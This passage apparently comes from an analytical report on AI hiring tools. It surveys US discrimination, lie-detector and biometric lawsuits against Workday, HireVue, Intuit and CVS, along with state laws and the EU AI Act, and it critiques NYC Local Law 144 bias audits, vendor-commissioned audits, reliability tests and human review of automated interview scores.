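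In June 2026 Lin went further and held that, under California's employment discrimination law, an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers'. Lin also allowed applicants from other states to use the law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

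Lin has also allowed applicants over 40 to bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Workday points out that two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees can bring such claims under this statute, HR Dive reports. In July 2026 Lin refused to let the company appeal the question before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still remove the age claims.

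All these rulings assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

#### Proving that the software did it

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim since Lin provisionally allowed it to proceed as a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined, and that recruiters' role must be examined job by job. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

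Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so a feature could considerably lower applicants' chances while the typical rejection looked the same. But it shows that applicants can learn little from their own experience about whether software scored them.

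Workday's own tests might help to answer the question, but in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, Law360 reports. Under US law, a company that relies on privileged tests in its defence generally has to disclose them, so the privilege is most useful for tests the company does not want to use as evidence.

### Cases about recorded interviews

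#### Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint for D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked five tax seasons for the financial software company Intuit. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, and Intuit then required a HireVue video interview with about a dozen spoken questions. She asked for a person to caption them. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she couldn't find that option and had to use her web browser's automatic captions.

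Intuit rejected D.K., and a later email advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". She alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed her deaf accent badly and scored her lower as a result. She accuses both companies of violating the ADA, Title VII and Colorado's anti-discrimination law.

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit had not used any HireVue AI-based assessment. Intuit called the allegations meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, D.K.'s claim about scoring fails. Her claim about captions doesn't depend on whether AI scored the interview, because deaf applicants need to understand the questions either way.

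D.K. inferred from the generic wording and return address of her feedback that software had written it. She may have been wrong, but nobody had told her how Intuit would assess the interview. A one-sentence explanation from Intuit could have prevented this part of the dispute.

The complaint also describes an earlier scoring error that Intuit did not correct. Software at Intuit measured how closely staff followed scripts on calls, and it gave D.K. lower scores because it misrecognized her speech. According to D.K., her supervisors said they couldn't measure her more accurately, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. The move raised her overall performance scores, but the faulty measure remained in place for other deaf employees.

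The complaint went to the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page from lawyers on D.K.'s side, lists no outcome, and no ruling or settlement has become public.

#### CVS and the lie-detector law

Brendan Baker applied for a job at the American pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 and took a HireVue interview. He later sued CVS, but not HireVue, under a Massachusetts law that bans lie detectors in hiring. The law's definition of a lie detector includes any device whose results someone uses to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty of an individual". In his *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Baker alleges that HireVue used technology from the company Affectiva to track expressions such as smirks and contempt, and that the resulting score partly reflected integrity.

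Removing face analysis might not have satisfied this law, because its definition also covers written examinations and could arguably include a text-only integrity score. Courts would have a reason to hesitate before reading the definition so broadly, since it could then also cover many ordinary honesty questionnaires.

They haven't had to decide. CVS asked the court to dismiss Baker's other claim, that its application forms lacked a notice about the ban, and the judge refused in February 2024. The parties settled that July on undisclosed terms, according to HR Dive (2024). Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that Baker's lawyers sued two more retailers over missing notices within two months of the settlement. The minimum award is $500 per violation, so an employer that omitted the two-sentence notice could owe 2,000 applicants a total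 of $1 million.

#### HireVue and Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before collecting someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, filed in 2022, people who took video interviews allege that HireVue collected their facial data without proper consent. A federal judge let the main claims proceed in February 2024, the last widely reported ruling in the case.

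The Illinois and Massachusetts suits are easier to bring than a discrimination claim because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a score was wrong, but this also makes them a weak way to hold anyone accountable for scores. Someone who got the job could recover as much as someone the software misjudged, and a vendor could comply fully by improving its consent form.

#### Aon

The ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 to investigate Aon, whose hiring assessments include one that scores video interviews. It argued that Aon's marketing was deceptive because the tools disadvantage autistic people, people with mental health disabilities and some racial groups. The ACLU also filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to HR Dive, Aon replied that its tools meet industry best practices. Neither agency is publicly known to have reached a finding.

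An FTC complaint targets what a vendor tells its customers, so it could succeed even if courts decided that only employers make hiring decisions. But the FTC chooses which complaints to pursue, and applicants can't appeal if it does nothing.

### State laws

**Illinois** has the law that fits recorded interviews most closely. Under its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse applicants' videos must tell them beforehand, explain in general how the AI works and get their consent. Applicants can have the video deleted within 30 days of asking. Employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to meet in person must also report the race and ethnicity of those they select and reject. The Act sets no penalty, and employers may be able to avoid reporting simply by having a recruiter approve the software's list, since they would then not be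 relying solely on AI.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has also barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, whether or not they intended it. Applicants can enforce this law through a state agency and the courts.

**California** applied its discrimination rules explicitly to automated hiring systems in October 2025. Under the rules, a vendor that performs an employer's hiring functions can count as the employer's agent, and employers must keep the systems' data for four years. Analysing tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate, for example against disabled people. Anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim, so employers have a reason to test before anyone sues. The test results can still stay secret, as the *Workday* ruling on privilege shows. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses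 to tell applicants about automated hiring decisions and explain them on request.

**Colorado** has no specific law on AI hiring in force. It passed a broad one in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law will let people who receive an unfavourable decision learn what part the software played, correct wrong data and ask for human review. D.K. had to rely on Colorado's older discrimination law, which remains in force.

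The federal government opposes much of this legislation. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's original law. A dispute over its replacement could leave employers unsure which duties will last.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before anyone is harmed. It classes software as high-risk if the software evaluates job candidates, helps decide admission to education or helps public authorities examine visa applications. Vendors of high-risk software must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, document how the software works and design it so that people can oversee it. Organizations that use the software must assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs and tell applicants about it.

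Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will generally not apply to a system on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities will eventually have to comply even when they use older systems. An applicant interviewed in Paris today therefore depends mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

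The Act also limits how far an employer can shift responsibility to a supplier. An employer that gives a general-purpose chatbot a rubric and uses it to score interviews may count as the provider of a new high-risk system. It would then have a provider's duties as well as its own. That would be a heavy burden for a small company, but otherwise nobody would have checked whether the chatbot was suitable for scoring interviews.

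The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment and admissions. The ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, so a vendor could hardly sell Aspiring Minds' scores for positive emotion to a European employer now. It doesn't cover inferring enthusiasm from a transcript, though that inference may be no more reliable.

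This ban does not cover border authorities, so the Act gives anxious travellers less protection than anxious job applicants. The Act also does not bind a British university that screens its own applicants in Britain for the Home Office.

### Whether a signature settles it

Vendors commonly promise that a person makes the final decision, but that doesn't necessarily make this person, or their employer, the only one responsible. They should still bear some responsibility, because applicants need someone who can change the result, and an employer that could blame its software would have little reason to choose it carefully. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

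But making the employer responsible doesn't release the vendor. If a doctor gives the wrong treatment because of a faulty thermometer, the doctor may be at fault for not taking a second reading, and the manufacturer is still at fault for the thermometer. Lin's ruling on California law treats Workday similarly to the manufacturer.

A person can sign off on a decision without making a judgment. California's new privacy rules count a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A recruiter who approves 121 rejections without opening a recording doesn't meet that standard. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in the SCHUFA case when it asked how strongly the lender relied on the score.

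Signing can also put the blame on someone with little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A visa caseworker makes a visible mistake if she overrules the software's flag and lets in someone who never attends a class, but her manager will probably never find out if she follows the flag and refuses a genuine student. She therefore has good reason to agree with the software, even though her name is on the refusal if a court later overturns it.

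The person who signs also cannot easily notice an error that affects a whole group. If half of all applicants pass an interview but only two of the ten who stammer do, a careful recruiter could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. If the same thing happens at ten employers, 20 of 100 applicants who stammer pass, and the probability of a result that low by chance is below one in a billion. Only the vendor can combine the results, and only if its customers record who stammers and share the data.

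The vendor should therefore have to look for such patterns and pay for the harm when it doesn't. But it can't give Dana another interview, so the employer has to keep her recording and be willing to reopen her case. The recruiter can fairly be held responsible for how she judged the recordings she watched, but not for a transcription error that nobody gave her the means to find.

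## Audits and safeguards

Outsiders need a way to check that vendors have looked properly for unfair patterns in their scores. The usual method is a bias audit, in which an outside firm examines whether a system's results differ by group. New York City was the first place to require such audits for commercial hiring software.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must ensure the audit is done, but the vendor may commission it, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor can't work for or have a financial interest in either company, and can't have helped to develop or distribute the tool.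 An ordinary fee from the vendor evidently doesn't count as a financial interest. The city doesn't approve or license auditors.

For a tool that scores people, New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* set out the calculation. The auditor finds the median score of everyone in the data, then each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio is

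group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

The auditor calculates the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer then publishes the rates and ratios, the number of people in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data and the date of the audit.

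The city's rules include an invented example in which an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women's impact ratio is 0.82. Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. With groups this small, chance could explain much of the difference. But Local Law 144 requires no action on the results even when groups are large, so the employer could publish the table and keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

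### A good ratio at the wrong cutoff

About half of applicants score above the median, but an employer that takes 20 of 141 applicants passes only 14%. In the earlier arithmetic, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations gave an impact ratio of 0.89 when half of the higher-scoring group passed and 0.78 when a tenth did. If two groups have the same median but one has a narrower spread, the official ratio is 1.0 no matter how few of that group reach the top tenth. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested the formula and an earlier draft of it, which compared average scores, on a range of theoretical examples. They concluded that neither version can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

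The city's rules use actual selection rates when the tool itself selects people or sorts them into groups. Software that marks each applicant "advance" or "reject" therefore gets a more realistic audit than software that produces a score and lets the employer choose the cutoff.

The median also works badly when many people get the same score. For example, if a language model rates applicants on a five-grade scale and gives most of them "Leaning Hire", that grade is the median.

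| Rating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 10% | 5% |
| At the median | 76% | 81% |
| Below the median | 14% | 14% |

Group B's impact ratio is 0.5 if the auditor counts only people above the median, and 1.0 if people at the median are also counted. The city's definition uses the word "above", as Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) point out in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*.

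Combining data from different jobs can hide further differences. The city lets an auditor pool results from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of work. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examines 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored from online games. Across all the applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the usual 0.80 threshold for adverse impact. When the researchers examined each position separately and corrected for the number of statistical tests, they found that the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for those positions.

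*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) illustrates the difference with data from Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which suggests no problem, but the impact ratio at the shortlisting stage for full-time jobs was 0.76.

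An auditor could avoid most of these problems by calculating the ratio for each job at the cutoff the employer actually used. Small employers would have too few applicants for a clear result, but a result reported as uncertain is better than a reassuring one based on other employers' jobs.

### How many employers comply

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached by other means. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer that says it gives the interview score and the résumé equal weight needs no audit, and outsiders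 can't easily check whether its recruiters do so.

Employers that expect a bad result have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so published audits probably give too favourable a picture. *Auditing the Audits* analyses all 116 audits its researchers could find up to early November 2024 and concludes that they are incomplete evaluations of bias, contrary to what employers and vendors have suggested. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime.

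The city hasn't enforced the law vigorously. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the auditor's independence, the data and the methods, among other things. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

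The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers if nobody checks for violations.

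### Two audits that vendors commissioned

Two published audits of interview software show how widely audits can differ. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the author Cathy O'Neil, reviewed HireVue in 2020. BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa, reviewed Eightfold's AI Interviewer in 2026.

| | ORCAA on HireVue | BABL AI on Eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pre-built assessments for early-career jobs | Differences in scores, governance and risk assessment |
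| Evidence | Documents and discussions | Eightfold's own test results, documents and staff accounts |
| Client | HireVue | Eightfold |
| Validity | Only whether scores match trained raters' scores or psychometric test results | Not assessed |
| Disability | Discussed with an advocacy group, with little data | Not assessed |
| Language | Studies of accents unfinished | Not assessed |

#### ORCAA and HireVue

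ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates how the assessments could fail, then agreed on remedies with HireVue. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concludes that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also says that the audit was not comprehensive and excluded assessments HireVue customises to predict a client's own outcomes, such as sales. It adds that ORCAA relied on HireVue to report which remedies were in place.

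One of those remedies may not have helped the applicants it affected. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. This happened more often to some ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by software, after which the groups no longer differed in how often they went to human review. But an applicant who says "I don't know" might well do better with a person than with the software, and ORCAA gives no figures on how the change affected scores.

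HireVue had compared native with non-native speakers, but ORCAA doesn't report the results. HireVue had not compared regional accents and was still studying how accents affect transcripts. It commissioned a separate audit that year from Landers Workforce Science, an organisational psychology firm (HireVue, 2020).

The strongest criticism concerned how HireVue publicised the audit. HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's favourable conclusion in a press release that presented the company as a leader in transparency. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that the release misrepresented the audit, which had not independently analysed HireVue's data or models, and criticises HireVue for putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are "simply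 good PR". ORCAA was fairly candid about the audit's limits, but someone who saw only the press release could easily have thought that ORCAA had tested the software.

#### BABL AI and Eightfold

Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026) gives far more numbers and lists most of the limitations. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and BABL AI audited them. Eightfold says the audit fee didn't depend on the result.

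The best evidence is on gender. It comes from real interviews with 1,250 men and 395 women, in which 75.4% of the men and 74.7% of the women scored at or above the median, an impact ratio of 0.99. Given the sample sizes, the true ratio is probably between 0.93 and 1.06. The comparison excludes another 1,235 applicants who had not stated their gender.

However, the audit counted people at or above the median, while the city's definition counts only those above it. Almost three-quarters of applicants passed the audit's cutoff. Since at most half can score above a median, nearly a quarter must have scored exactly at it. At such a lenient cutoff, even a gap of a third of a standard deviation between groups would give a passing ratio of about 0.84.

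The evidence on race comes from simulated applicants. Eightfold had a language model play 12 personas under names typical of different groups, producing 238 interviews for each of seven groups. All the ratios were at least 0.96. This is reasonable evidence that a name alone makes little difference to the score. But the same language model generated every applicant's answers, so the test can't detect whether the software gives real people from some group lower scores because of their phrasing, accent or transcription errors. The city allows test data when real data are too scarce, but sets no standard for the quality of the test data.

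BABL AI also passed Eightfold on governance and risk assessment, after checking that someone was responsible for managing bias and that the company kept a register of risks. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which sets out this method, includes these checks because calculations alone can miss harms. The checks make it more likely that someone will act on a problem, but they are not evidence about the scores.

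#### A more independent audit

Brookings prefers an audit of pymetrics by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined source code and data for seven models, some chosen at random. They received their funding before delivering the results and kept the right to publish. They found that pymetrics built its models to meet the legal standard on group differences. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* later found adverse impact in about a tenth of the company's positions. The findings are compatible because a model can meet the standard on the data used to build it but miss it when different people apply, so even a good audit before release can't replace checks on real applicants.

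### A fuller test

A bias audit that finds equal pass rates doesn't establish that the scores are accurate, because random scores would also pass. Zhao and Wei identify the strongest claim each kind of evaluation can support, and argue that a broader claim needs new evidence. For interview scores, an employer or regulator would need at least five kinds of evidence.

**Rescoring.** The tester takes a few hundred past answers, from terrible to outstanding, and has the software score each one ten times. The most useful result is the share of applicants who pass the employer's real cutoff on some runs and miss it on others.

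In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better-qualified applicant in 96% of pairs. The researchers also reworded résumés without changing the qualifications, and found that models often preferred one version when they should have declared a tie.

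The same method would work for interviews. If Dana's rubric rewards checking that a remedy holds, adding a sentence about checking should raise her score, deleting her question to her colleague should lower it, and rewording the answer should not change it. The test requires no human ratings or performance records, so a regulator could run it with access only to the software. It would show whether the scores follow the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes good workers.

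**Swapping transcripts and voices.** A person corrects the automatic transcripts of several hundred real answers, and the software scores both versions. The difference between the scores is the effect of transcription errors, which the tester can compare across accents. For software that uses audio, the tester then changes the voice and keeps the words the same.

**Following up outcomes.** To check whether scores predict performance, an employer can hire a few people who scored below the cutoff as well as people who scored above it, hide the scores from their managers, and compare the scores with performance a year later. A precise estimate requires many hires. With 100 hires, an observed correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from 0.05 to 0.42. With 400, the range narrows to between 0.15 and 0.33. Only large employers, or vendors that combine several customers' results, could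 learn much from this check.

Local Law 144 requires an annual audit, and DCWP's guidance doesn't mention model changes. A vendor could pass an audit and replace the language model the next day. Rescoring a fixed set of answers after every change to the model, prompt or speech recognition would cost little and would show within hours how the scores had changed.

#### The Scale Collapse checklist

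*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* argues that reliability tests should be as mandatory as bias audits, and proposes five minimum requirements for language models that score interviews.

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Result in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings use the whole scale | Entropy as a share of its maximum | At least 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Repeated ratings agree | Intraclass correlation | At least 0.75 | 0.16 to 0.85 |
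| Different models agree | Krippendorff's alpha | At least 0.667 | 0.52 |
| Ratings don't depend on the type of question | Standard deviation of a model's average ratings across questions | At most 0.30 | 0.075 to 0.684 |
| Ratings match people's | Correlation with human ratings | At least 0.60 | Not measured |

The second requirement is sensible, provided the test includes answers of varied quality. The first is risky on its own because a model that rated people at random would pass easily, and an accurate model would fail if the applicants were alike. The fourth has a similar flaw, because a model could fail it by correctly rating some answers higher than others. GPT-5.4-pro had the best intraclass correlation but missed this threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

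The audit also reports that GPT-5.4-mini meets four of the five requirements, but its own table gives that model an intraclass correlation of 0.34, far below the threshold. HireVue's scores have an average correlation of 0.66 with trained raters, which would satisfy the last requirement, but their correlation with job performance is only 0.24. The checklist is useful for rejecting unstable systems, but it doesn't cover accents, group differences or later performance, so passing it would not be enough to justify using a score.

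### Withholding a recommendation

Software could also do less harm by making no recommendation when an answer contains too little evidence. Alsayed tested this idea on synthetic interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Each system could advance the applicant, reject them or make no recommendation.

The simplest system scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria and withheld a recommendation if the average was middling. A second looked for positive or negative evidence on each criterion. A third also required quotations that appeared in the answer. The full system added a stability rule: if three versions of an answer had the same content, it made a recommendation only when all three led to the same decision.

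The final test used 216 answers. Coverage is the share of answers on which the system made a recommendation, and disagreement is the share of those recommendations that differed from a reference judgment.

| System | Coverage | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Evidence on each criterion | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) |
| Evidence with checked quotations | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) |
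| Full system | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) |

The full system made 30 more recommendations than scores alone and had four more disagreements. Its disagreement rate was 3.80%, compared with 1.95% for scores alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores alone had the lower rate but withheld 62 recommendations when the reference judgments called for withholding only 22, so at least 40 of those withheld were for answers that the references treated as clear enough to decide.

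The stability rule helped little in this test. It withheld 11 more recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the references. In each of those ten cases, the system had advanced two versions of an answer and withheld judgment on the third, so the rule blocked all three. The rule had done better in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it blocked had disagreed with the references. A majority rule might keep more of the good recommendations, but Alsayed didn't test one. Real applicants give only one version of each answer, so an employer would have to generate the others.

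Five of the full system's seven disagreements involved answers written to contain too little evidence, where it should withhold judgment. All these results are provisional at best. The reference judgments came mostly from the same family of models that wrote the answers and can contain the same mistakes as the systems' judgments, so agreement between them may overstate accuracy. The study contains no real applicants and can't show whether withholding judgment would make hiring fairer or more accurate.

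Withholding a score protects Dana only if the employer does not treat "not enough evidence" as a rejection. An AI interviewer can ask her whether the new arrangement lasted. Asynchronous interviews don't allow follow-up questions, so in that case her recording should go to a recruiter.

### Notice and alternative formats

New York employers must notify applicants ten business days before using a covered tool, say what qualities it assesses, and explain how to request an accommodation. A notice on the employer's website is enough, even if it doesn't mention the particular job, so someone who applies through a jobs board may never see it.

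A clear notice may reduce exaggeration, as it did in the study by Lakhiwal and colleagues. Most other safeguards also depend on notice, since applicants can't request another format or contest a score they don't know about. But notice doesn't correct a bad score, and an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse the interview.

HireVue says that some customers ask deaf candidates questions in sign language on video and let them sign their answers, which the software doesn't score. This alternative format removes the risk of a bad transcript, but a recruiter may have no score to compare with everyone else's and may leave the recording until last. To find out whether the format is fair, an employer would need to compare how long these applicants wait and how often they advance with the figures for other applicants. An employer with only a few such applicants a year should review each case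 instead of relying on a ratio of advancement rates.

Applicants who ask for an alternative may have to reveal a disability before anyone has considered their application. An employer can avoid this by offering everyone a choice, such as a recording or a phone call, without requiring a reason.

### Whether reviewers follow the score

Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer sometimes rightly disagrees with the software. In high-volume hiring, the reviewer may not look at the applications at all. The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications, and the software recommended against 42% of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* assumes those applicants were rejected because nobody could review so many. This is plausible, but the data record the software's recommendations, not the employers' decisions. The paper also cites research on hiring with fewer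 applications, in which recruiters shortlisted 18 to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half, so reviewers don't always follow a ranking.

Human reviewers can follow an automated score closely even when it is biased. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between equally qualified applicants using résumés and a simulated AI's recommendations. When the AI strongly favoured one racial group, participants followed its recommendations up to about 90% of the time. The participants were not filling a real job, and a recruiter who must work with the person hired may take more care. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer will correct a biased score.

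The Monash experiment offers a rough benchmark for employers. The recruiters there didn't see the software's scores, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.43. If both follow bell curves, the share of the software's bottom half that recruiters would place in their own top half is

1/2 − arcsin(0.43)/π ≈ 0.36

If reviewers could advance half of all applicants but advance only 2% of low scorers, the employer should suspect that the reviewers are following the score or not watching the recordings.

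A high rate of overruling doesn't prove that reviewers are judging well either, since the Monash recruiters predicted careers less well than the software. A better test would show reviewers the same recordings with randomly altered scores. If they rate an answer much higher when the screen shows 4.1 than when it shows 2.9, they are relying on the number. The employer should run this test on past recordings so that no one loses a job because of an altered score.

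The simplest remedy is to have reviewers give their own rating before they see the software's. This takes longer than approving a list, but it gives the employer an independent human rating to compare with the software's. The employer could then send large disagreements to a second person, as Virginia Tech does with essays.

### Appeals

An appeal lets the applicant point out a mistake that the reviewer missed. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says that candidates who want to challenge a decision must go to the hiring company, because HireVue's platform doesn't make the decision. The employer is the right one to reopen an application, but it will often need the vendor's help to find out what went wrong. A useful appeal would give Dana her transcript and send her recording to someone who hasn't seen the score and can reinstate her application.

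Appeals can uncover many errors. Thousands of people won appeals over the TOEIC cancellations, but only after losing their visas. An appeal against a job rejection has to be much faster, because the employer may fill the vacancy within weeks. Such an appeal also mainly helps people who suspect a mistake and have the confidence to complain.

Employers can find some of the other mistakes without waiting for appeals. After each hiring round, a recruiter could watch 50 randomly chosen recordings from below the cutoff, without seeing the scores. If each recording has five answers of 1 minute 45 seconds, this takes about seven hours. If she would have advanced none of the 50 candidates, she would probably have advanced fewer than 6% of all those below the cutoff. If she would have advanced 15, the employer can invite them to live interviews before it fills the job, and learn whether her judgments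 or the software's scores were more accurate.
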